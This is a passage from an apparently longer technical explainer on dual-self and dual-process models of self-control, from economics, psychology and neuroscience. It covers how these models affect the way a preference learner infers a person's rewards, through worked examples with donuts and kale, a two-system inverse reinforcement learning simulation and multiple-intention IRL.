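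Fudenberg and Levine use this difference to explain a paradox of Matthew Rabin's about risk. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at any wealth below $350,000. If their utility depends only on total wealth, at a wealth of $340,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which few people would do. In the nightclub model, the person spends small winnings immediately and so compares them with the cash in their pocket. With logarithmic utility, someone carrying less than $2,100 refuses the small bet if they would spend the whole $105. They would bank most of the large prize, so they compare it with their total wealth and accept that bet. Fear of theft could also explain why people refuse the small bet, because it might lead them to carry so little cash that a loss would reduce what they could spend that evening. But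 they could take small winnings home and save them, so fear of theft predicts little caution in choosing between gambles that offer only small gains, while the nightclub model still predicts considerable caution.

Fudenberg and Levine's model sometimes makes different predictions from beta-delta discounting. Suppose a student must write a report in one of four weeks, and the effort required is 3 in week one, 5 in week two, 8 in week three and 13 in week four. Under beta-delta discounting, a sophisticated student with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 would wait in week three, because an effort of 13 next week counts as only 6.5 now, less than 8. Knowing this, the student would write the report in week two, because 5 is less than 6.5. In week one, the student waits, because writing the report in week two counts as only 2.5, less than the 3 it would take now. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, willpower multiplies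 the effort by 1 + γ in every week when waiting is possible, so week one is always better than weeks two and three. The student therefore writes the report in week one or puts it off until week four. Some readers thought this prediction was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine replied that real deadlines involve chance and changing circumstances, and that they knew of no experiment that settled the matter.

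### One preference over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from a single person instead of two selves. In the first period the person chooses a menu, and in the second they choose something from it. The person has one stable preference over menus, which, if it satisfies certain axioms, takes the form

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the options in menu A. The function u ranks options by how much the person would want to commit to them in advance, and v ranks them by how tempting they are when the time comes. From the menu, the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The self-control cost is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one the person picks.

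Suppose u(kale) = 1, u(donut) = −1, v(kale) = 0 and v(donut) = 1. A menu with only kale is worth (1 + 0) − 0 = 1, and a menu with only a donut is worth (−1 + 1) − 1 = −1. When both are on the menu, kale has a total of 1 + 0 = 1 and the donut has a total of −1 + 1 = 0, so the person eats the kale. But the menu is worth only 1 − 1 = 0, because the v of its most tempting option, the donut, is subtracted. The person would give up as much as one unit of utility to remove the donut, even though they wouldn't eat it.

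A stronger temptation makes commitment more valuable, but only up to a point. If v(donut) is 1.5, the person still eats the kale, and removing the donut is worth 1.5. If v(donut) is above 2, the person eats the donut. The menu with both is then worth −1, the same as the donut alone, so removing the donut is worth 2 however tempting it becomes.

Once at the counter, the person behaves exactly like someone whose only reward function is u + v. The separate functions affect only the choice between menus, so they are hard to infer from behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) presents the model as time-consistent, because the preference over menus never changes. The two periods still allow reversals, since a person may order only kale a week ahead and then take a donut at the counter without changing their mind about either menu.

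Fudenberg and Levine's model with a cost proportional to γ is a special case of this formula, in which u is today's pleasure plus the discounted value of the future and v is γ times today's pleasure. Gul and Pesendorfer's version is more general in one respect, because v can be any ranking, not only one that tracks immediate pleasure. The Academy also notes that Bénabou and Pycia rewrote Gul and Pesendorfer's theory as a planner-doer model, so economists can interpret the same mathematics as describing either one person or two selves.

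### When another temptation changes the choice

One of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, set-betweenness, requires the combination of two menus to be no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. In the example, the menu with both foods is worth 0, between 1 and −1. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a person is equally likely to crave donuts or crisps, and resisting either craving lowers their utility by 1. A menu of kale and donuts then lowers their expected utility by 0.5, as does a menu of kale and crisps. A menu with all three lowers it by 1, so it is worse than either smaller menu.

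Another difficulty is the assumption that each unit of willpower is equally hard to exert, however much a person is already using. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin in which people memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With both desserts in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. If memory and willpower draw on the same limited resource, then using more willpower should also make it harder to exert any more. Fudenberg and Levine prefer this assumption, but they acknowledge that the results fit equally well if mental load makes every unit of willpower harder to exert by the same amount.

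The two assumptions make different predictions when a third option is available. Suppose that, before any self-control cost, kale is worth 10 to the person, frozen yogurt 8 and a donut 0. Their temptation values are 0, 1 and 3, and the cost of resisting is the square of the gap in temptation.

| Menu | Value of choosing kale | Value of choosing yogurt | Value of choosing the donut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
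| Kale and yogurt | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | – | Kale |
| Kale, yogurt and donut | 10 − 9 = 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 | Yogurt |

When a donut is added to the menu, the person switches from kale to yogurt as a compromise. No single ranking of the three foods can produce both choices. A cost proportional to the gap can't either, because adding the donut would change the values of kale and yogurt by the same amount. Rising costs also mean that more people should choose fruit when they have only a 50% chance of getting the dessert they pick, because halving the temptation more than halves the cost of resisting it. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to rising costs, keeping set-betweenness but dropping the independence axiom, which rules out this effect of chance. The pension example also needs rising costs, because with a constant cost per unit, a pension smaller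 than the person's existing savings would leave total saving unchanged.

### Who would pay to remove the donut

Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, which Fudenberg and Levine compare with their own, treats self-control as either costless or impossible. In a "cool" mode the person chooses freely, and in a "hot" mode they consume the addictive good regardless of what they would otherwise want.

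| Model | Whose preferences | How the conflict is resolved | Is resisting costly? | Would the person pay to remove a donut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated beta-delta discounting | One reward function, weighed differently at each date | Each dated self anticipates the later ones | No | Only if they expect to eat it |
| Thaler and Shefrin | A planner and a series of doers | The planner uses guilt or rules | Yes, unless a rule does the work | Yes, even if they would resist it |
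| Fudenberg and Levine | A long-run self and short-run selves that share current utility | The long-run self alters the short-run self's utility | Yes | Yes, even if they would resist it |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | One person with a commitment ranking and a temptation ranking | The person maximises u + v | Yes | Yes, even if they would resist it |
| Bernheim and Rangel | A cool self that a hot mode can override | The current mode decides | Free when cool, impossible when hot | If they fear a hot mode |

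The models differ most clearly on people who would resist temptation. A sophisticated discounter judges a menu by what they will choose from it, so adding a donut they are sure to refuse doesn't make the menu worse. In the models where resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, the donut makes the menu worse even for someone who never gives in.

Commitment can also backfire. Fudenberg and Levine mention smokers who buy single packs, although cartons are much cheaper, to avoid having many cigarettes at home. If shops could legally sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up and then smoke more. Others might cut down or quit, so the overall effect is unclear.

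### Selves of equal standing

In the planner-doer model and Fudenberg and Levine's version of it, the long-run self is in charge, though exerting control lowers its utility. Fudenberg and Levine also treat the long-run self's utility as the obvious welfare criterion, because it shares the short-run selves' tastes. The reduction to one objective depends on the long-run self caring about the whole future, including the utility it will lose to self-control later. Fudenberg and Levine report O'Donoghue and Loewenstein's result that if each period's long-run self ignores the willpower that later ones will need, the long-run selves play a game against one another, and the person behaves like an ordinary beta-delta discounter.

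No dated self in such a game has authority over the others, and all of them can lose as a result. Suppose a chore costs 1 on the day and brings a benefit of 1.5 the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Each day's self refuses, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1. But if the person did the chore three days in a row, the first day's self would value the plan at −1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, and the later selves would gain more. Shefrin sets out a similar general result for hyperbolic discounters, in which the plan they can trust themselves to follow is worse, in every dated self's view, than some other plan they cannot carry out.

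*A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) describes another group of models, in which each self knows something the other does not and the two either try to coordinate or work against each other. Poor communication between them can then cause a mistake even when neither is tempted. These models predict that a person will make the same error in any mood, unless they know they are prone to it.

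In Embrey's own framework, chance partly determines which self acts. The deliberate self overrides the impulsive one with a probability that varies between people and situations, and may be lower when someone is tired, drunk or under stress. If the impulsive self acts at eight snack breaks out of ten, the person eats eight donuts and two smoothies, even though each self always chooses the same snack. Embrey contrasts this with heavy discounting, in which a person considers tomorrow but gives it little weight, so they still chose the outcome. In Embrey's framework, the person may have eaten the donut without considering tomorrow at all.

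## Dual-process theories in psychology and neuroscience

Embrey's distinction between deliberate and impulsive selves comes from psychology. According to dual-process theories, people think in two ways. Fast thinking, often called system 1, is automatic and nearly effortless, like reading a word on a sign. Slow thinking, or system 2, takes effort, like multiplying 23 by 18.

Dual-process theories describe how people process information and do not by themselves imply that the two kinds of processing serve different wants. A driver may brake by reflex or slow down after thinking about ice, and in both cases wants to avoid a crash. Careful thought can also serve a craving, as when someone plans a detour to buy a pastry.

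Researchers often claim that the two systems differ both in how they process information and in what they value. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026), a study of choices between sooner and later rewards, describes system 1 as intuitive and prone to impulsive behaviour, and system 2 as analytic and favouring long-term benefits. Favouring long-term benefits is a matter of values, but intuition and analysis are kinds of processing, so a designer could accept that people think in both ways and still give each person one reward function.

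### Habit and planning

Reinforcement learning shows how two processes can serve one reward. In model-free control, a person stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η [r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate η sets how much one experience changes the stored value. In model-based control, the person works out the value of each action at the time of choice, using a mental model of which actions lead to which outcomes. Many researchers treat model-free control as an account of habit and model-based control as an account of planning. Kool and colleagues (2018) explain that looking up a stored value is quick, while planning takes more time and effort but can adapt to a new goal without relearning.

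Both methods draw on the same rewards, so they often lead to the same action. They conflict when a stored value is out of date. Psychologists create this conflict in devaluation experiments, which Drummond and Niv (2024) describe. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat should press less if it acts on the outcome it expects, but carry on if it has merely learned to respond to the lever. In early experiments, rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing.

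Suppose a person has bought snacks from the same counter for years. A donut brings a reward of 10 and a kale smoothie brings 6, and the person's stored values match these rewards. The person then starts a medicine that makes sugar taste foul, so a donut now brings 2. The person knows about this side effect. Their reward function has not changed, since it always gave low numbers to foul-tasting food.

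Someone who plans compares 2 with 6 and buys the kale smoothie, while someone who relies on stored values compares 10 with 6 and buys the donut. With η = 0.2, each bad donut lowers the stored value of donuts, from 10 to 8.4, then to 7.1, 6.1 and 5.3. The second person therefore buys four donuts before switching to the smoothie.

A preference learner that assumes people choose by current value would infer from four donut purchases in a row that the person prefers donuts. If the Boltzmann formula with α = 1 applies to the stored values, the odds of buying a donut on the first day are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. Given many such first days, the learner would infer that the donut is worth 4 units more than the smoothie, when it is actually worth 4 units less. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) warn in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people can make the same mistake about one another,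 since much behaviour reflects past reinforcement and not an efficient plan.

In this example, experience soon corrects the habit, whereas a tempted dieter might buy donuts for years because every donut still tastes good. But the correction depends on the bad result following quickly. If the harm appears months later, it may never lower the stored value, and an observer could easily mistake the habit for a lasting taste.

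A person with both kinds of control needs some way to settle disagreements between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the less uncertain method controls behavior, so that each is used where it should be most accurate. Their rule compares two estimates of the same reward, whereas the planner and the doer in the planner-doer model disagree about what matters.

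### How much people plan

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game in which planning and stored values lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, the player chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. The player then made a second choice, which sometimes won money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

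Suppose a player picks symbol A, which leads to the pink screen with probability 0.7, but lands on the blue screen and wins. Model-free control raises the value of A because choosing it ended in a win. Model-based control raises the value of the blue screen, which symbol B reaches with probability 0.7. If the estimated chance of winning is now 0.6 on the blue screen and 0.5 on the pink one, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so a model-based player would switch to B.

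The players' choices showed signs of both strategies. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the two values,

V(a) = w Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) Q_stored(a)

and found a median w of 0.39, with wide variation between players. Both values estimate the same winnings, so w describes how a person computes value and not what the person wants. In the medicine example, a person with w = 0.39 and no noise would buy one donut, which would lower its combined value from 6.9 to 5.9, and then switch to kale.

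Many later experiments agreed with this result. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists nearly twenty reports in which a mixture explained human choices better than either strategy alone. But simulations by Feher da Silva and Hare showed that a planner who misunderstands the game can look like someone who mixes planning with habit. As they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study habits, but noticed that rewards sometimes made their players less likely to repeat a choice, which neither strategy could explain. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they gave players more detailed instructions, with a story about causes and effects in place of abstract rules, and the model-free influence almost disappeared.

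Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take model-free strategies for planning, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulating some versions of the game in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports no sign of model-based planning in its version, even among healthy players. An estimate of w therefore depends on what researchers assume players believe about the game, just as an inferred taste for noodles depends on whether researchers assume the walker thinks the shop is open.

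Better instructions do not remove every automatic influence. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) told 504 people that a card's colour predicted its reward and its position on the screen did not, and required everyone to pass a quiz on these rules. After winning with a card on one side, players were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose that side again, although the next round offered two different colours. The effect appeared with both abstract and story-based instructions, and in a separate experiment with 158 people it persisted over three days of practice. Players who relied more on position chose worse and earned less.

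Participants in this experiment had no reason to prefer the left side of the screen, but a preference learner that assumed optimal choice could infer a slight preference for whichever side had just produced a reward.

Some habits may not involve stored rewards. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was rewarded. Frequent responses became more habitual, even in a task with no external rewards. Such a habit would be harder to lose than the one in the medicine example, because each donut would strengthen it regardless of the taste. The number of past purchases would then affect the person's choices without indicating how much the person valued any of those purchases.

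### One value signal or two

Habit and planning can both serve a single reward, so evidence that people use both does not show that they have two sets of wants. Brain-imaging experiments have tested more directly whether people have two valuation systems. These experiments usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

According to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012), McClure and colleagues (2004) ran the first imaging study of choices between sooner and later rewards. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger one at least two weeks later. Payments ranged from $5 to $40 and arrived between the day of the experiment and six weeks afterwards. Each participant received one of their chosen payments, picked at random.

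The researchers linked the two parameters of beta-delta discounting to different parts of the brain. They proposed that limbic regions, which respond strongly to reward, produce the extra weight on the present that β represents, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex and related regions account for the steadier discounting that δ represents.

Limbic regions, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active whatever the delay, and more so for difficult choices. When people chose a later payment over money that day, these regions were more active than the limbic ones. When people took the money that day, the two sets of regions were about equally active.

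A single valuation system could explain part of this pattern. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 per day, $20 in two weeks is worth about as much as $11.80 today. A region that tracked only the current value of the options would therefore respond more when one of them was immediate. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, found that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked the value each person placed on delayed money, as inferred from that person's choices. McClure and colleagues had linked all three regions to immediate reward.

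Results in adolescents also count against the idea that the striatum responds only to immediate rewards. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that the left nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when participants chose the larger, later payment. The researchers suggest that participants chose to wait mainly when they valued the later payment highly, which fits Kable and Glimcher's account.

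Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, tested the two accounts using food choices. They asked 37 dieters to rate 50 foods for taste and for health, then to choose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both. Based on these choices, they classed 19 dieters as self-controllers, who turned down most foods they found tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone.

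In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked how much the dieter wanted to eat each food. This activity reflected both taste and health in self-controllers, but only taste in the other group. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) was more active when dieters resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. If the DLPFC held a separate value for health, its activity should have correlated with the health ratings, but it did not. Hare and colleagues concluded that the DLPFC adjusts a single value signal in the vmPFC.

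Their account amounts to a weighted sum:

value = taste + h × health

where h is the weight that a dieter gives to health. If a donut scores 2 for taste and −3 for health, its value is 2 when h = 0 and −1 when h = 1. The dieter eats it in the first case and refuses it in the second, because the neutral food is worth 0.

The brain scans cannot show whether h was low among the 18 dieters who chose by taste because they cared little about health or because they cared but failed to use that concern when choosing. DLPFC activity was higher when members of this group resisted, which suggests that control played some part, but scans of this kind show only correlation. The first analysis also found no connection between the DLPFC and the vmPFC during the task, and the researchers proposed a route through a third region.

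A later study from Rangel's laboratory complicates the idea of a single signal. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* reports that Hutcherson and colleagues found signs of a struggle between value systems in the ventromedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers speculated that the dieters in the earlier work had shown no such struggle because they were more used to controlling themselves.

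Even firm evidence of a single value signal would not show that a person has one set of wants, because two sets could combine into that signal just before the person acts, as taste and health do in the weighted sum. Activity in two brain regions would not establish two sets of wants either, since the regions might handle different parts of one calculation.

### Disputes over the two systems

Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two kinds. Keren and Schul (2009) and Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) criticise theories in which system 1 is fast, effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and system 2 is the opposite in every respect. These features need not occur together. An experienced driver, for example, steers on purpose but with little effort. If a process can have or lack each of four features, 16 combinations are possible, but a strict two-system theory allows only two.

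Research on habits has a similar difficulty. Nebe and colleagues compared six laboratory tasks meant to measure habit, including a version of Daw and colleagues' game. They found no evidence that the tasks measure the same thing, and no association between the tasks and the everyday habits participants reported. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) also notes that researchers study habit and planning using different behaviours from those they use to study automatic and controlled processing, although the brain regions proposed for the two can be similar. A designer therefore cannot assume that a measure of habit also shows how much someone relies on system 1.

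Evans and Stanovich reply that critics treat dual-process theories as a single theory, though they accept that some objections work against some versions. In the version they prefer, autonomous processes supply a default response, and reasoning that relies on working memory sometimes overrides it. The two kinds of processing often differ in speed and effort, but these differences do not define them. Ben-Artzi and colleagues' results fit this view, because people with lower working memory capacity learned more from a card's position, which was irrelevant.

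This narrower definition avoids the problem that the features don't always occur together, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. *Dual Process Theories in Behavioral Economics and Neuroeconomics*, a critical review, raises this concern about attempts to repair dual-process theory. If automatic responses can be slow and deliberate ones quick, reaction times alone can't be evidence against the theory. The definition also doesn't require either the default or the override to have its own reward function.

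Grayot (2019), in *From selves to systems*, examines attempts to combine economists' multiple-self models with psychologists' dual-system theories. Grayot argues that the resulting models are ambiguous, both conceptually and about what the "selves" and "systems" are supposed to be, and that this can lead to scientific misunderstandings. In McClure and colleagues' experiment, for example, β and δ are parameters in a formula with one reward function. Linking a brain region to β does not make that region a self with its own aims, though the result is easy to misread that way.

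### Three structures for a preference learner

A designer could use the formula for V, with its weight w on planned values, as a behavioural model with one reward and two ways of computing its value. The learner would need to know or estimate the person's past experience, because stored values depend on it. In the medicine example, a record that begins on the day the taste changed would not contain the good donuts that explain the bad choices. With a longer record, the learner could infer that the donut used to be worth 10 and is now worth 2.

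Another design gives taste and health separate reward functions, and a controller sets the weight h according to circumstances, such as how distracted the person is. A constant h would merge the two rewards into one, so the learner needs data on the same person's choices under different conditions. It can then estimate how h varies, but it still needs a welfare criterion to determine which h represents the person's good.

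A third possibility is that people deliberate to different degrees along a continuum instead of switching between two systems. Daw and colleagues placed each player somewhere between pure planning and pure reliance on stored values, and kept the weight w constant throughout the game. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, argue that the balance also responds to the demands of the environment. A preference learner could let w vary with time pressure, practice or the amount at stake. Feher da Silva and Hare go further. They think people use a wide variety of mental models that no single scale between habit and planning can capture.

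| Structure | Why a dieter might buy a donut | What the learner has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, two ways of computing its value | The stored value is out of date | The reward, past experience and the weight on planning |
| Two rewards, one controller | Taste outweighs health because h is low | Both rewards and how h changes |
| Continuum | The dieter deliberated too little to take the current value into account | The reward or rewards, and the degree of deliberation in each situation |

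Letting the degree of deliberation vary makes a model more realistic but can also make it useless for inferring what a person wants. In the medicine example, the person buys a donut on the first day if w is below 0.5 and a smoothie if it is above 0.5. If the learner can fit a separate w to each purchase, it can explain either snack without changing its estimate of the reward, as long as the donut's stored value stays above 6. The choices can count as evidence about the reward only if the learner ties w to something it can observe, such as how long the person took to choose.

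## Recovering two reward functions from one person's behaviour

In Peysakhovich's dual-system model, the balance between a person's two reward functions depends on how soon each reward will arrive. An observer can usually see this timing, so a learner doesn't have to fit a separate weight for each choice.

System 1 likes sugar, so its reward function r₁ gives a donut 1 and a kale smoothie 0. System 2 cares about the diet, so r₂ gives the donut −1 and the kale 1. System 2 makes the choice, but it pays a self-control cost proportional to what system 1 gives up:

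cost(a) = ψ [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

Here a* is system 1's favourite option, and ψ (psi) sets the cost of overriding system 1. The person picks the option with the highest value of r₂(a) − cost(a). The donut is system 1's favourite, so it carries no cost and is worth −1. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the person eats kale now if ψ is at most 2. Fudenberg and Levine's simplest cost has the same form, although their two selves enjoy the present in the same way.

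If the snack will arrive tomorrow, system 1 discounts it by γ₁ and system 2 by γ₂, which is closer to 1. The donut is then worth −γ₂ and the kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person orders kale if

ψ ≤ 2γ₂ / γ₁

With γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, this limit is 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut today. If the two systems discounted at the same rate, both limits would be 2 and the reversal would disappear, because r₂ + ψr₁ would act as a single reward function.

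Suppose only donuts will be available at lunch tomorrow, and the person can pay today to have kale there too. Someone with ψ above 2 would eat the donut anyway, so they would pay nothing. Someone with ψ = 1 would eat the kale, but the effort of resisting the donut would reduce its worth from 1 to 0. Lunch would improve by only 1, from −1 to 0, instead of by 2. System 1 also does better without the kale on offer, so even ordering it can take self-control.

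### Planning a walk with two systems

Over a sequence of choices, the penalty for overriding system 1 depends on what system 1 expects to happen next. Peysakhovich works out two versions of the model, in which "naive" and "sophisticated" describe system 1's foresight, not the whole person's.

A naive system 1 expects to get its way from the next step onwards. Taking action a in state s then costs

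ψ [V₁*(s) − Q₁*(s, a)]

where V₁*(s) is the most that system 1 could get from this state, and Q₁*(s, a) is the most it could get after action a. Neither quantity depends on system 2's plans. A computer can therefore work out the costs in advance, subtract them from system 2's rewards and solve the result as an ordinary planning problem.

A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts the policy π that the person will follow. System 2 then chooses π to maximise

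V₂(s, π) − ψ [V₁(s, π₁*) − V₁(s, π)]

where V₁ and V₂ are each system's expected discounted rewards, and π₁* is the policy that would suit system 1 best. The term V₁(s, π₁*) is the same whatever policy the person follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves the compromise objective:

V₂(s, π) + ψV₁(s, π)

System 1 discounts more steeply, so it influences this sum less when rewards are further away. Peysakhovich's simulation uses ψ = 5 and the discount factors above. With these values, the two snacks contribute the following amounts.

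| Steps until the snack | Donut: 5 × 0.6ᵗ − 0.99ᵗ | Kale: 0.99ᵗ | Choice at equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | Donut |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.99 | Donut |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.98 | Kale |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.97 | Kale |
| 4 | −0.31 | 0.96 | Kale |

From four steps away, the person would rather have nothing than a donut, but within a step of the donut they would eat it. So if they want to reach the kale, they need a route that stays clear of the donut.

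To find such a route, Peysakhovich's algorithm keeps estimates of V₁ and V₂ for every square on a grid. It picks the action with the highest Q₂ + ψQ₁ on each square, updates both estimates and repeats. Peysakhovich argues that every round improves the policy, so the algorithm must end with the best one. This argument fails when the discount rates differ. For someone standing beside the donut, a switch from kale to donut raises the compromise objective. Evaluated from four steps earlier, the same switch lowers it, because the donut counts as −0.31 from there. If the algorithm settles, it has found a policy in which each choice is the best response to the person's later choices, like the plan of a sophisticated present-biased person.

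### Why the naive version keeps its distance

In the simulated grid, the walker starts in a corner and can move in four directions until they reach either a donut or a kale smoothie. System 1's ideal route leads to the donut, and system 2's is the shortest path to the kale. Under both versions of the model, the walker reaches the kale by a detour around the donut. The detour is much wider when system 1 is naive.

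Peysakhovich explains the difference with a two-stage game. The player can stop at either stage, and gets a donut only by choosing "go" both times. Suppose the player will stop at the second stage if they reach it. A sophisticated system 1 expects to miss the donut, so it loses nothing if the player stops at the first stage. A naive system 1 still expects the donut, so stopping carries a penalty at either stage, and a larger one at the second, when the donut is closer. With ψ = 0.5 and γ₁ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.3 at the first stage and 0.5 at the second, so the player does better to stop at the first.

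The same thing happens at every step of the walk. With the simulation's values, the naive version incurs a penalty of 3.2 for a step away from the donut when the donut is one move away, but only about 0.41 when it is five moves away. Each extra step on the way to the kale reduces the kale's value to system 2 by just 1%, so the naive version loses less by taking a long detour than by resisting the donut up close.

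Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments. The two versions predict different detours, so researchers could test them by observing which routes people take.

### From the walk back to the rewards

To infer the rewards, a learner puts the Q-values from either version into the Boltzmann formula and looks for the four rewards, one for each snack in each system, that make the observed steps most likely. The learner cannot separate system 1's rewards from ψ, because doubling r₁ and halving ψ leaves every choice unchanged. It can still infer whether system 1's reward for a snack is positive or negative.

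Peysakhovich generated 50 walks from each version, each of which could start on any square without a snack. The simulated walkers chose with very little noise (α = 100), so they nearly always took the best action. Three learners, all given the true discount rates, then analysed both sets of walks. One assumed a single reward function, one a naive system 1 and one a sophisticated system 1.

| Learner's assumption | Walks from the naive version | Walks from the sophisticated version |
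|---|---|---|
| One reward function | Person likes donuts | Person likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong preferences |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Right order of preferences | Only system 1 likes donuts |

The single-reward learner wrongly gave the donut a positive reward because it had no other way to explain why walkers who started close to the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this inference might offer a donut to someone who would otherwise have no snack. If having nothing is worth 0 to both systems, the person would take the donut, because refusing would carry a self-control penalty of 5. System 2's reward would then be −1 instead of 0.

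This failure also depends on the learner attaching rewards only to the two snacks. The naive version is mathematically an ordinary planner with an extra penalty for each step away from the donut. A single-reward learner that could assign such penalties could reproduce the naive walks exactly. It would treat the penalties as part of what the person wants, whereas the dual-system learner treats them as the effort of resisting.

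The results for the mismatched dual-system learners give a designer some reason to assume a sophisticated system 1 when unsure. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one grid with one set of parameters, and Peysakhovich doesn't explain the asymmetry.

The walkers in this experiment were also simulated, and they followed the same equations that the successful learners assumed. The experiment shows that the method can recover two reward functions when a person has two and the learner is given the discount rates. With real people, the learner would have to estimate those rates too, and an error could lead it to attribute a choice to the wrong system.

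Finding the best-fitting rewards was difficult even on a small grid. Every guess requires solving a new planning problem, and methods that improved a guess by small changes gave very poor answers. Peysakhovich instead used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make new ones. This method is slow, and the shortcuts that speed up some single-reward methods do not work for two systems.

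The model also assumes that both reward functions are fixed and that both systems plan ahead. Peysakhovich notes that system 1 may instead learn from experience, the way habits form. The conclusion that a donut makes the person worse off still depends on treating system 2's reward as the person's true utility.

### Compromise at each step

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied a similar compromise to real people. They asked 25 students to walk across a virtual room containing a path, red obstacles and blue targets. The students were always told to follow the path, and in some conditions they also had to avoid the obstacles, collect the targets, or do both.

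The model gives each of these goals its own reward r and discount factor γ. An object at distance d contributes

r × γᵈ

and the walker chooses the step with the highest total over all the objects. An obstacle with a low γ matters only when it is close, while a target with a high γ can attract the walker from across the room. Zhang and colleagues estimated the rewards and discount factors from the students' movements, and the fitted model predicted their routes with high accuracy.

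This model calculates each goal's value as if the person will pursue only that goal from then on and walk straight to the object. A naive system 1 makes the same mistake. But the students had no reason to regret pursuing any of these goals, so the experiment shows that people can combine several goals at each step, but not that they have conflicting selves.

### One reward in charge at a time

In another group of models, different reward functions control the person's behaviour at different moments, as with Embrey's impulsive and deliberate selves. To see how this differs from compromise, suppose a third snack, a granola bar, is worth 0.8 to system 1 and 0.5 to system 2, and ψ = 1. Under the compromise objective, the bar scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the kale 1 and the donut 0, so the person takes the bar. If the systems alternate, the person takes the donut when system 1 is in control and the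 kale when system 2 is, and takes the bar only by mistake.

Researchers often call each of the alternating reward functions an intention. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) lets the intention differ between records of behaviour but not within one. For example, a driver might be going shopping on one trip and rushing to a meeting on another. If the driver labelled each trip with its intention, the learner could run ordinary IRL on each group of trips with the same label. Without labels, it has to infer the groups and their reward functions together.

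The learner does this with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two calculations. It starts with random guesses at each reward function and at how common each intention is. It then works out the probability that each record came from each intention:

P(intention j | record) ∝ (share of intention j) × (probability of the record under reward j)

Suppose one reward function leads a person to choose donuts 90% of the time, another leads them to choose donuts 20% of the time, and the two are equally common. A day with three donuts and one smoothie has a likelihood of 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.073 under the first and 0.2³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.006 under the second. The probability that the first reward function produced that day's choices is therefore about 0.92.

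The algorithm next runs IRL once for each reward function, each time using every record weighted by these probabilities. The day in the example counts 0.92 towards one reward and 0.08 towards the other. The algorithm also updates the share of each intention, then returns to the first calculation and repeats.

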